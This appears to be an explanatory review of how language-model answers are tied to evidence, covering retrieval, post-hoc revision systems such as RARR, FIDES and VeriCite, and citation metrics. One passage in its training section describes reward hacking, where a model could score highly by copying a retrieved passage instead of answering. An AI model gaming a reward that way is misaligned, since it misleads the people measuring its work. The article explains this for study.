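# Checking and revising a language model's answer after it is written, versus training the model to ground it

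## How a model's answer can be tied to evidence

Attribution means linking a statement in a language model's answer to a source that supports it. Language models produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. A reader who has the source can check whether it supports the statement. Research on attribution has grown quickly. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) counted 28 papers on generating text with evidence from 2023 and 96 from 2024.

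One broad strategy for tying a model's answer to evidence is to let the model write as usual, then use a separate pipeline to search for evidence and revise whatever the evidence does not support. The other is to train the model itself to look for evidence, cite it and judge whether it is good enough.

A small invented case helps with the vocabulary. Suppose someone asks a model about the Ellery Bridge and gets this answer:

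> The Ellery Bridge opened in 1931. It is 420 metres long. Its builders chose steel because stone would have cost more.

Each sentence here is a claim, a statement that someone could check against evidence. Retrieval is the search for that evidence, on the web or in a fixed collection of documents. Suppose it finds two passages, a town history that gives the opening date as May 1931 and a county survey that gives the length as 380 metres. The town history supports the first claim and the county survey contradicts the second. Neither passage supports or contradicts the third claim, though it may well be true.

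Attribution would link the first sentence to the town history. Grounding concerns how the model first writes the answer. A grounded answer contains only claims that the evidence supports, so it would have given 380 metres and left out the price of stone.

### Why attribution is not truth

Suppose the county survey lists the bridge as 380 metres long because of a typing error, and its true length is 420 metres. An editor who changes the answer from 420 to 380 metres to match the survey makes it false but fully attributable. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) mostly avoid the term "fact-checking" for their system because a claim can match its source even when the source is wrong. The standard definition of attribution does not include the quality of the source, which is measured separately.

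The right answer can depend on how the question is worded. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If the user asks who holds the office today, a model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but wrong, while a model that gives the newer name is right but has no support from the passage. If the user asks who held the office according to the document, the old name is correct.

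Misleading passages can lead a model to answer most questions wrong. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, took questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and gave the model passages that asserted the misconception. Accuracy was 15.0%. They intended this as a worst case, and ordinary search results are rarely so uniformly bad. They also point out that the final answer does not show which source determined it. A model that answers "no" about the knuckles may have detected the conflict, or it may have answered from what it memorised in training without using the passage.

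### Why supplying passages is not enough

A model can also fail when it is given the right passage, by adding to it, ignoring it or contradicting it. Studies before the RARR paper had documented all three failures.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured both failures, repeating a false answer from a passage and failing to use a true one, on the same questions. It used 3,629 questions about dated news events, with three passages for each: one with the true answer, one with a planted false answer, and one that left the question open. The six models, all from 2024 and 2025, could use both the passage and their own knowledge. On events later than their training data, they gave the planted answer between 71.6% and 94.1% of the time, which is unsurprising since they had little other information. On older events, many of which they could answer unaided, five of the models still gave the planted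 answer 33.9% to 82.1% of the time. When the passage was true and the event was later than their training data, the six models answered correctly only 71.6% to 86.9% of the time.

Lai and Huang tested an instruction that told models to assess a passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline. For GPT-5.1 on the older events, adoption of false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, while accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer. The instruction combined a check with a rule that the passage takes priority, and further comparisons on recent events suggest that the rule, rather than the check, pushed models towards the false answers.

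Studies differ on how often models follow a passage that contradicts their memory, partly because the evidence is worded differently. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares one result in which models answered from memory 47% of the time with another in which they followed the passage 96% of the time, and attributes the gap to how coherent the contradicting evidence was. Models seem less likely to follow a passage with a single name swapped than a full, consistent false account.

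Explicitly telling a model to stay within a document does not reliably keep its answer grounded. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored 15 models on whether their long answers stayed grounded in a document supplied with the question. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%, while GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recalling facts and using search, but lower on grounding, at 69.0%.

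Web search does not eliminate hallucinations, which are plausible claims without support. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) required models to cite sources in long conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, then fetched the cited pages to check whether they supported the text. The strongest setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time.

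### Where evidence can enter

Evidence can reach an answer before, during or after the writing, and training can change what the model does at each of these moments.

In the most common method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program uses the question to find passages and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. Schreieder and colleagues found that 58% of the 126 approaches in their survey that use outside evidence work this way; in another 20%, the user supplies the documents. In the bridge example, the prompt would include the county survey, so the model would have a fair chance of writing 380 metres. But a search based only on the question can miss evidence for some of the answer's claims, such as the price of stone in an answer about the Ellery Bridge.

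A model can also search while it writes. When it needs the length of the bridge, for instance, it issues a query, reads the result and continues writing. Self-RAG, for example, is a model trained to decide when to retrieve and to judge how well the retrieved text supports its answer. Only 4% of the approaches in the survey searched this way, though its collection of papers stops in February 2025. Each query can build on the last, which is useful when one fact is needed to find the next. Mistakes can also build up. Huang notes that one wrong name early on can send the remaining searches towards a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

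In post-hoc revision, the system searches for evidence about the claims in a finished draft, then edits or deletes the claims that the evidence does not support. The best-known example is RARR, which generates search queries from a draft and edits the draft to agree with the results. The survey puts 18% of approaches in this group. Because the draft shows exactly which claims need evidence, the system can search for the length of the bridge and for the reason its builders chose steel. But editing can also change the answer's intended meaning, so researchers also measure preservation, which is how much of the original intent and wording survives.

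If a model must select supporting sentences before it writes, its answer is easy to check, but missing a sentence at the start can keep a true fact out of the answer. A model that writes first can connect facts in ways no single passage does, but someone then has to trace each connection back to a source.

Self-critique is harder to classify. A model can review its draft after writing it or grade each sentence as it writes, but neither kind of review necessarily brings in new evidence. A model that misremembered the length as 420 metres may well approve that figure again when it checks it against the same memory. Huang cites tests on reasoning tasks in which models that tried to correct themselves without outside feedback sometimes left errors in place and sometimes introduced new ones. Critique that uses a retrieved passage differs because the passage can contain something the model did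 not know.

Citation training happens before any user asks a question. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model cites and uses sources better whenever it writes. Of the studies in the survey, 45% trained a model in some way, 78% used prompting (instructions and examples given at the time of use), and some did both.

Real systems combine these methods. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for legal, tax and journalistic work that has search tools and was trained by reinforcement learning on long research tasks, with rewards for faithful use of sources and accurate citation. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested a pipeline for scientific questions that retrieves passages first and corrects the citations after the answer is written. The pipeline did better on grounding and attribution, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus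 4.7 gave more relevant answers with looser citations. The comparison between post-hoc revision and training is therefore mostly about where in a system to put the effort.

### How to measure support

The basic test of whether a source supports a sentence is human judgment. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a sentence as attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the source, this is so." The reader must first be able to interpret the sentence. "It is 420 metres long" doesn't identify what is being measured, so the sentence to test is "The Ellery Bridge is 420 metres long."

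The test allows some inference. In one example, the claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. The claim passes because a reader can work out his age from the two dates. Claims that need more background knowledge are harder to judge, and readers may disagree about them.

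Human judgments are slow and expensive, so most experiments use a support checker, a model that estimates whether a passage supports a sentence. Early checkers were mostly entailment models, trained on pairs of texts to recognise when one follows from the other. More recent work often instructs a general language model to make this judgment.

Support checkers make it possible to score citations in bulk. The usual scores are citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their claim. Suppose the first sentence of the bridge answer cites both the town history and the county survey, the second cites the county survey, and the third cites the town history. Only the first of the three claims has full support, so citation recall is 1/3, or 33%. Of the four citations, only the town history for the opening date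 supports its claim, so citation precision is 1/4, or 25%.

These scores come from ALCE, a benchmark that relies on an entailment model and that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). For precision, a citation earns credit only if all the citations on its sentence together support the whole sentence. Even then, it gets no credit if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations can do so without it. The county survey fails this second condition on the first sentence because it contains no opening date and the town history is enough.

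The rule is sometimes too harsh. If a source supports half of a sentence and nothing supports the other half, the citation scores zero. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related case in which one source covers a whole sentence and a second covers only part of it. ALCE marks the second citation as redundant, though a careful human writer might well have included it. ALCE's automatic verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision, which is good enough to compare systems that differ by a wide margin but less reliable for ranking systems a point or two apart.

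Neither score covers citation faithfulness, the further question of whether a correct source actually influenced the model when it made the claim.

### Training and reward

When a support checker's verdicts are used to revise or select answers, or to train the model, the checker acts as a critic as well as measuring support. Its mistakes then affect what the model writes. How this works in training depends on the method.

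In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions paired with the answers they want, such as answers that cite the right passages. They then adjust the model's parameters so that each word of an example answer becomes more probable given the words before it. The model learns to imitate the examples, including any careless citations they contain.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but no examples of right ones. The model writes its own answers, often several to the same question, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward. Training then makes higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. The score can come from human raters, a model that predicts their preferences, or a support checker. Developers often use supervised fine-tuning first so that the early answers are good enough to be worth scoring.

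Both strategies for attribution go back to systems from 2021 and 2022. Google trained its dialogue model LaMDA on human annotations to consult outside sources and revise its draft replies. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite were trained to produce answers with references, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning.

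Rewards need care because training responds only to the score. Suppose a support reward equals the share of an answer's sentences that a support checker accepts. The original bridge answer scores 1/3, and changing the length to 380 metres and deleting the sentence about steel raises the score to 1. But a single sentence copied from the town history also scores 1, even if the user asked how long the bridge is and the sentence doesn't give the length. The ALCE team deliberately tried a similar shortcut by submitting the top retrieved passage as the answer, with a citation to itself, and its citation scores were almost perfect. ALCE's separate fluency test exposed the trick, and when the team submitted only the passage's first two sentences, the correctness test exposed it. A model in training may find such shortcuts without anyone intending it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model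 scores higher on the measure used to train or select it without getting better at what the measure was meant to capture.

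## RARR: searching for evidence after writing, then editing

RARR, short for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision", takes a finished passage from any language model and returns a revised passage with a short list of evidence. Gao and colleagues at Google, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Irvine built it in 2022. They thought language models had become good at deciding what an answer should discuss and how to present it, but often got particular facts wrong. So an editor could keep most of the answer and change only the facts that the evidence contradicted.

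The team did not train a model to edit. For most steps, they prompted PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, with a few worked examples of the step, a technique called few-shot prompting.

### From draft to revised answer

One of those worked examples is about the nasal cycle, in which airflow shifts from one nostril to the other and back. The researchers wrote it by hand to show PaLM what to do, so it illustrates how RARR should behave and is not a result. The first of the draft answer's four sentences describes the switching, and the second reads "When you sleep, you switch about every 45 minutes." The third says the switching prevents mucus build-up, and the fourth names the cycle.

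RARR first has PaLM read the draft and write questions to cover everything in it that needs checking. In this example, there are four: whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. PaLM does this three times with some randomness, and RARR pools the results, since a single attempt may miss something. When the researchers inspected 40 passages by hand, the questions covered every aspect of the text in more than 80% of them.

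RARR then sends each question to Google Search and takes five web pages. It moves a window of four sentences across each page to produce candidate snippets. A smaller model scores each snippet for relevance to the question, and RARR keeps the highest-scoring one. For the question about how often the nostrils switch, the snippet gives an average of about two hours and cites a small 2016 study in the journal *PLOS One*.

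PaLM then runs the agreement check on the draft, one question and its snippet. It writes out the answers that the draft and the snippet each imply, then judges whether they match. If they do, RARR leaves the draft unchanged. In the example, 45 minutes and two hours do not match, so RARR moves on to an edit.

PaLM first identifies the part of the draft that is wrong, then rewrites the passage with as little change as possible. For example, it changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest as it was. PaLM occasionally rewrote a passage so heavily that it resembled the snippet more than the draft, so RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text. RARR repeats the check, and the edit if necessary, for every question, each time using the latest version of the passage.

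Finally, RARR assembles a report of at most five snippets. For every possible selection, it takes the highest relevance score among the selected snippets for each question and adds these scores up. It then keeps the selection with the largest total. One snippet can cover several questions, so five are usually enough.

The example also shows how an edit can go wrong. The draft made a claim about sleep, which neither the question nor the snippet mentions. The snippet appears to refer to *Measuring and Characterizing the Human Nasal Cycle* (Kahana-Zweig, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues, 2016), which recorded the airflow of 33 people for 24 hours. Airflow switched between nostrils about every 2.02 hours when people were awake and every 4.5 hours when they were asleep. The edited sentence is therefore closer to the truth than the draft, but still wrong.

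### How to score an edit

An editor could get perfect attribution by replacing the answer with a retrieved document, much like the shortcut ALCE tested. RARR therefore measured preservation as well as attribution.

To measure attribution, human raters applied the "According to the source" test of Rashkin and colleagues to each sentence of the passage. A sentence scores 1 if at least one snippet in the report supports everything in it, and 0 otherwise. The attribution score, *A*, is the average of the sentence scores. The rule is permissive because a sentence passes even if another snippet contradicts it.

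Preservation has two parts, and the first is intent. Raters gave a revision 1 if it completely kept the intent of the original and 0 otherwise. They compared the kind and amount of information in the two passages and ignored differences in the facts, so a simple correction does not count against the editor. For example, two passages can have the same intent even if they give different figures for the budget of Britain's health service.

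The second part is edit similarity, which penalises unnecessary rewriting. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

edit similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the original)

A negative result counts as 0. In the nasal-cycle example, turning "45 minutes" into "2 hours" takes seven such changes, and the draft is 170 characters long, so the similarity is 1 − 7/170, or about 0.96.

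The preservation score for one passage is the product of the two parts, and *P* is the average score over all passages. A passage that loses its original intent gets 0, even if its wording barely changes.

The final score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, 2*AP*/(*A* + *P*). On one of the three test sets, RARR scored 43.4 for attribution and 83.1 for preservation, both out of 100, which gives a harmonic mean of 57.0. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is. An editor that replaced every answer with an unrelated document would score 100 for attribution and 0 for preservation, so its harmonic mean would be 0, although its ordinary average would be 50.

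### What RARR changed

For the main test, PaLM wrote answers to factual questions from the dataset Natural Questions and step-by-step reasoning for yes/no questions from StrategyQA. LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, wrote replies in conversations from QReCC. The test used 150 of these passages per dataset. The team compared RARR with two earlier systems that also search and revise, EFEC and LaMDA's own revision step. The table gives the human-judged scores, all out of 100.

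| Passages | Editor | Attribution, before → after | Intent kept | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
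| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

The "before" score measures the unedited passage against the evidence the system found. LaMDA did its own search, but the researchers gave EFEC the evidence from RARR's search, so EFEC and RARR have the same "before" scores.

RARR raised attribution by 8.0 points on Natural Questions, 7.0 on StrategyQA and 15.1 on QReCC, and it kept the intent of at least 90% of the passages. These scores are dated, since both the editor and the models that wrote the passages are from 2022. The gains were modest even for the time, and more than half of the sentences on every dataset still lacked full support after editing.

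The harmonic mean also gives a lot of credit for leaving text alone. An editor that attached RARR's evidence and changed nothing would have a preservation of 100. Its harmonic mean would be 52.3 on Natural Questions (RARR scored 57.0), 39.4 on StrategyQA (RARR scored 45.9) and 23.3 on QReCC (RARR scored 41.5). Editing therefore added less than five points to RARR's score on Natural Questions, and EFEC would have scored much higher on that dataset if it had not edited at all. The large gaps between RARR and the other systems mostly reflect how much the others damaged the original text.

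To see how much RARR could improve, the researchers edited 30 of the Natural Questions passages by hand until they judged every sentence attributable. Their edits scored 88 for preservation, which gives a harmonic mean of 93.6. RARR's preservation score of 83.1 was close to their 88, so nearly all of its shortfall came from sentences it had failed to support.

The edits also affected whether the passages still answered the question. When PaLM extracted a short answer from each revised Natural Questions passage, accuracy was about 5% higher than with the originals. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell for all three editors, by up to 2.6%.

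### Why the other editors changed the intent

Thorne and Vlachos (2021) introduced EFEC in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*. They trained versions of T5, a much smaller language model than PaLM, to rewrite false claims so that evidence from Wikipedia supports them. Their data came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose creators took facts from Wikipedia and altered many of them. The version in the RARR comparison was trained on altered claims paired with the original facts.

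Thorne and Vlachos knew that an edit can be supported by evidence without correcting the original error. For example, an editor could change the claim that France is in South America to "France is a republic", which evidence would support, but the right correction is that France is in Europe. But every FEVER claim is a single sentence, while the passages in the RARR test usually had several, and EFEC often squeezed a passage into one sentence or dropped the later ones. This tends to raise attribution, because one sentence is easier to support than several.

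One passage about a commission on government pay in India named the chairman and gave 2014 as the year the commission was created and 2016 as the year it reported. EFEC kept only the year of creation, so it scored 100% on attribution and 0% on preservation. RARR changed 2016 to 2015, the correct year, and scored 100% on both. LaMDA produced a chatty remark about the commission's recommendations on minimum pay and scored 0% on both.

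LaMDA's behaviour makes more sense in a conversation. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) trained it on dialogues in which crowdworkers looked up the model's claims and rewrote its replies where necessary. The trained model drafts a reply, sends queries to a search tool, and then writes the final reply. In one conversation, it drafted a reply praising the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne and claiming that she had inspired Miró. This was almost certainly false, because Gascoigne did not have a solo exhibition until the early 1970s, when most of Miró's career was already behind him. The search found nothing about this influence, but it returned a page about her background. The final reply mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture.

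That is a good reply to someone who wants to chat about art, but it is a poor edit because it replaces the claim about influence with an unrelated one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since LaMDA's developers did not aim for preservation. They had to invent a user's opening line, "Tell me something interesting," to use LaMDA on passages that weren't dialogue. They also accept that preservation matters less when many different replies would be acceptable.

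### What each step contributes

To see which parts of RARR mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time. They scored these tests automatically, using an entailment model instead of human raters to judge attribution, and edit similarity alone to measure preservation. The automatic attribution scores correlated at 0.74 with the human ones, though the model tended to accept some sentences that raters had rejected. The full system's harmonic mean of the two scores was 68.1 on Natural Questions, 60.0 on StrategyQA and 43.1 on QReCC. Over three runs on Natural Questions, the standard deviation was 1.0, so differences of about a point mean little.

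Without the agreement check, PaLM revised the passage after every snippet, even when there was no conflict. The score fell to 62.8 on Natural Questions and 41.2 on QReCC. On StrategyQA it stayed at 60.0, because slightly higher attribution made up for lower preservation. In one unnecessary edit, PaLM changed a draft that attributed the crown-of-thorns starfish's arrival on the Great Barrier Reef to ocean currents. The revised draft attributed it to ships' ballast water, but the snippet stated only that ballast water is a major route for invasive species in general.

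The draft itself can also be used as the search query, instead of questions. Searching with the whole passage worked badly, with scores of 63.8, 46.4 and 34.0 on the three datasets, because the results did not focus on the parts that needed checking. Searching for each sentence separately was almost as good as asking questions on Natural Questions (67.8) and slightly better on StrategyQA (61.2), but much worse on QReCC (32.6). Replies in a conversation are full of pronouns and references to earlier turns, which probably makes them poor search queries.

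Sentence queries also seem to depend on finding similar sentences on the web. PaLM's answers often resembled Wikipedia articles, so the researchers repeated the test with Wikipedia excluded from the search results. On Natural Questions, the score for sentence queries fell by 7.5 points, to 60.3, while the score for questions fell by 3.8, to 64.3. On StrategyQA, the scores fell by 4.5 and 2.4 points respectively.

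Another argument for searching with questions is that they are more neutral. One draft said that Georgia is known as the Peach State but that California produces the most peaches. Searching for the sentence itself found a page that supported it. Searching for the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article in which South Carolina had overtaken California, and RARR needed a larger edit to match it. The researchers used this case to show how sentence queries can encourage confirmation bias.

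But the draft was right. The USDA Economic Research Service's *California continues to lead U.S. peach harvest* reports that California produced 475,000 tons in 2022, and South Carolina came second with 67,400. California had also led for many years. A neutral question makes the search less likely to find only pages that agree with the draft, but it doesn't protect against a bad page, and RARR keeps only one snippet per question.

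The language model's size also mattered, mainly for editing. Using a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM for every step lowered the score on Natural Questions from 68.1 to 64.4. Using a smaller model only to write the questions lowered it to 67.4.

Later work, however, found that a small editor can do well if it is trained to edit. For *PURR* (2023), Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, including several of RARR's creators, had GPT-3.5 summarise web evidence into clean statements and then insert errors into them. They trained a version of T5 on about 6,000 of these examples to undo the errors using the evidence. Generating the data cost about $250. On the same test passages, PURR's automatic score on Natural Questions was 72.2, against 67.2 for RARR, and it also scored higher on the other two datasets. It ran far faster too. Chen and colleagues also found that some of RARR's edits lowered attribution,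 which RARR was designed to raise.

### Where the edits went wrong

RARR worked best on names and numbers. For example, it corrected the songwriter of "If She Knew What She Wants" to Jules Shear. It also made no edits to 90% of the Natural Questions passages that were already almost fully attributable.

Some of RARR's bad edits came from snippets that were accurate but irrelevant. One draft said that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC from September 1988 to May 1992. The search returned a page advertising the show on MeTV, a channel that broadcasts repeats. RARR changed the network to MeTV and kept the dates, which put the show on MeTV decades too early. The draft was right about NBC but wrong about the show's start, which was in March 1988, and the edit left that error in place. The agreement check should have prevented the edit, because repeats on MeTV do not contradict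 the claim that the show originally aired on NBC.

Other edits were correct in themselves but left the rest of the passage inconsistent. One StrategyQA question asks whether Homer Simpson needs two hands' worth of fingers to count to five. The draft said that he has five fingers on each hand and therefore needs only one hand. RARR found a page saying that he has four fingers and corrected the number but not the conclusion, so the revised answer says that he has four fingers and can count to five on one hand. Each edit deals with one question and one snippet, and no later step checks whether the reasoning still holds. This may partly explain why accuracy fell on StrategyQA.

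RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no support. In the Ellery Bridge example, it would probably change the length to 380 metres and leave the sentence about the price of steel, because nothing in the evidence contradicts it. Keeping such claims is sometimes right, as with "Video games require electricity", which needs no source and which web pages rarely state. But the researchers acknowledge that other unsupported claims are hallucinations that RARR should remove.

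RARR barely helped on some kinds of text. News summaries often mention people who are not widely known, and a search for where "John Doe" lives may well find a different John Doe. The automatic attribution score for these summaries fell from 18.3 to 16.9 after editing. For long answers to questions from an online forum, many of them matters of opinion, it rose only from 18.5 to 18.9. LaMDA raised attribution on the news summaries from 10.3 to 28.8, but by rewriting them, sometimes on another topic. The two systems had almost the same harmonic mean, 28.6 for RARR and 28.4 for LaMDA, so a single combined score can fail to distinguish an editor that achieves almost nothing from one that replaces the text.

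### The trade-off between attribution and preservation

Better language models have not removed the tension between these two goals. In a 2026 review, Huang still describes RARR's main limitation as the risk that a supported edit changes the original intent. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) provides the most direct recent test. It used answers that models had written from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked the unsupported words in these answers. A detector flagged 916 of the answers as faulty. The pipeline split them into 7,926 claims, and a support checker found 3,014 that the document did not seem to support.

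They then compared three ways to handle those claims. The first deleted them. The second replaced each one with text from the document where it could, and the third tried to rewrite it. If the new text failed a further check, the second and third methods deleted the claim instead. Suppose an answer says that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the document mentions only the 15 years. Deletion loses both facts, while a rewrite can drop the date and keep the possible prison term.

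Deletion kept 64.3% of the text on average, and rewriting kept 80.1%. But the share of answers with unsupported content fell further after deletion, by 39.2 percentage points compared with 28.4 after rewriting, according to one of the three language models used as judges. All three judges found the largest reduction after deletion, followed by replacement and then rewriting. The size of the reductions is much less certain than their order, because the judges disagreed widely and flagged most of the answers that the human annotators had marked as clean.

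The amount of text retained can also be misleading. In one case, the pipeline replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the document about the restaurant's confusing menu. The characters counted as retained, although the original point was gone. Human raters judging intent, as in RARR, would probably have noticed this, but edit similarity alone might not have shown it. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful, so they do not recommend any of the three methods over the others.

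The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that the annotators had marked as clean. Of the claims that the support checker rejected and that could be matched to the annotations, only 40% contained words that the annotators had marked. RARR left 90% of well-supported passages alone, but that figure is not directly comparable, because the pipeline's 176 answers were all ones that a detector had wrongly flagged. The systems also act on different signals. RARR edits when it finds a contradiction, which protects good text but lets many unsupported claims through. A pipeline that acts whenever support seems to be missing catches more of those claims, but it also loses sound material when its support checker is wrong.

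## FIDES and VeriCite: newer pipelines that split, check and delete claims

RARR writes questions about a whole passage, so it can miss a claim that none of its questions covers. Several pipelines from 2025 and 2026 first split the answer into claims, check each claim against evidence, and keep, edit or delete it. FIDES is similar to RARR but uses the claims themselves as search queries. VeriCite deletes statements that fail a check and writes a new answer from those that pass.

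### How FIDES splits and revises an answer

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, explain FIDES with a draft answer about Mount Rainier. One sentence, paraphrased, is that the volcano is among the world's most dangerous because it is close to heavily populated areas. In their example, a pipeline that searches with questions generates one about the mountain's height, which is irrelevant to the draft.

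FIDES instead has a language model divide the draft into sentences and replace pronouns with names, because a pronoun like "it" is of little use in a search query. The model then splits each sentence into sub-facts. The sentence about danger contains two: that Mount Rainier is among the most dangerous volcanoes, and that it is near heavily populated areas.

FIDES turns each sub-fact into a Bing query. It then selects a snippet, checks it for a conflict and edits the answer, much as RARR does. In the example, the draft puts Mount Rainier in Oregon and FIDES changes this to Washington. Finally, FIDES groups the snippets by sentence, so two sources can together support a sentence that neither supports alone. Like RARR, FIDES keeps a claim in the answer if it finds no evidence either way.

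Splitting can introduce errors, though they seem to be minor. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 hand-checked splits, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete division. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improves checking when each part has its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable, but otherwise it can make no difference or do harm. FIDES meets the first condition because it runs a separate search for each sub-fact.

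### FIDES compared with RARR

The comparison uses two measures, which Yan and colleagues call AR and AP. AR is the automatic attribution score from the RARR study. For each sentence of the answer, an entailment model called TRUE estimates the probability that each piece of evidence supports it. AR is the highest probability for each sentence, averaged over the answer.

A system can raise AR by returning more and more evidence, so AP measures how much of the evidence is useful:

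AP = length of the evidence that supports at least one sentence ÷ length of all the evidence

If a system returns 100 words of evidence and 40 of them come from a snippet that supports nothing, AP is 0.6. The actual measure counts tokens, which are words or word fragments. AF1 is the harmonic mean of AP and recall. None of these scores measures preservation.

The test used 150 questions from each of six datasets, with GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. All of these models are now old. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5, multiplied by 100. It leaves out the sixth dataset, MuSiQue, because GPT-3.5 could not answer many of its questions.

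| Dataset | RARR: AR before → after editing | FIDES: AR before → after editing | RARR: AF1 | FIDES: AF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 61.9 → 64.5 | 80.1 → 79.9 | 63.1 | 82.9 |
| Mintaka | 53.9 → 62.4 | 67.1 → 68.4 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| Natural Questions | 50.8 → 55.6 | 66.5 → 68.1 | 53.4 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA | 28.1 → 32.5 | 47.9 → 49.0 | 30.8 | 52.7 |
| HotpotQA | 38.4 → 51.9 | 60.8 → 61.7 | 46.6 | 64.4 |

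On average, FIDES's AF1 was 19.1 points higher than RARR's with GPT-3.5 and 13 to 14 points higher with the other three models. But FIDES had nearly all of this advantage before it edited anything. Its edits changed AR by less than two points on every dataset in the table, while RARR's changed it by up to 13.5. So FIDES is mainly a better way to find evidence for what a model has already written. Yan and colleagues suggest that its conflict check misses small errors and that some of its edits are wrong.

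Part of the gain comes from searching with claims and part from the rest of the design. When the researchers kept sentence splitting and evidence grouping but searched with questions instead of claims, AF1 on Natural Questions was 60.2, between RARR's 53.4 and the full system's 71.4. On HotpotQA it was 44.1, slightly below RARR.

Without a preservation score, we cannot tell whether FIDES keeps the intent of an answer as well as RARR does. AR also matches human judgment only roughly. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.75 on Natural Questions but only 0.54 on Mintaka.

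### VeriCite: check the draft, then write again

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is a three-stage pipeline that starts from five passages a search program has retrieved for the question.

1. The language model reads all five passages and drafts an answer with citations. TRUE then tests whether the passages cited for each statement, taken together, entail it. VeriCite discards any statement that fails.
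2. The model reads each passage separately and decides whether it helps with the question. If so, the model answers from that passage alone. TRUE tests these statements too, and VeriCite labels the survivors with the passage's number.
3. The model combines the surviving statements from both stages into a final answer. It may reorder them, remove repetition and merge citations, but its instructions forbid it to change their meaning.

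FIDES searches for evidence about particular claims after the answer is written. VeriCite searches only before writing, so its only post-hoc steps are the checks, the second reading of the passages and the rewrite. If the first draft includes a true fact that none of the five passages contains, VeriCite should delete it, whereas FIDES would search for evidence about it.

The researchers compared VeriCite with a plain prompt that gives the model the same passages and asks for an answer with citations. The table averages results over five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Correctness is the share of reference answers or claims that the model's answer includes. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

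| Dataset | Correctness: plain prompt → VeriCite | Citation F1: plain prompt → VeriCite |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 38.4 → 41.3 | 71.5 → 75.4 |
| ELI5 (how, why and what questions) | 13.6 → 11.8 | 39.4 → 52.3 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 46.4 → 46.5 | 41.3 → 52.8 |
| MuSiQue (two to four steps of inference) | 12.4 → 11.8 | 19.7 → 29.6 |

Citations improved on every dataset, most of all on ELI5. Correctness also suffered most on ELI5, where it fell for all five models. On MuSiQue, correctness rose for three models and fell for two, including Llama 3 8B, which dropped from 12.2 to 8.4.

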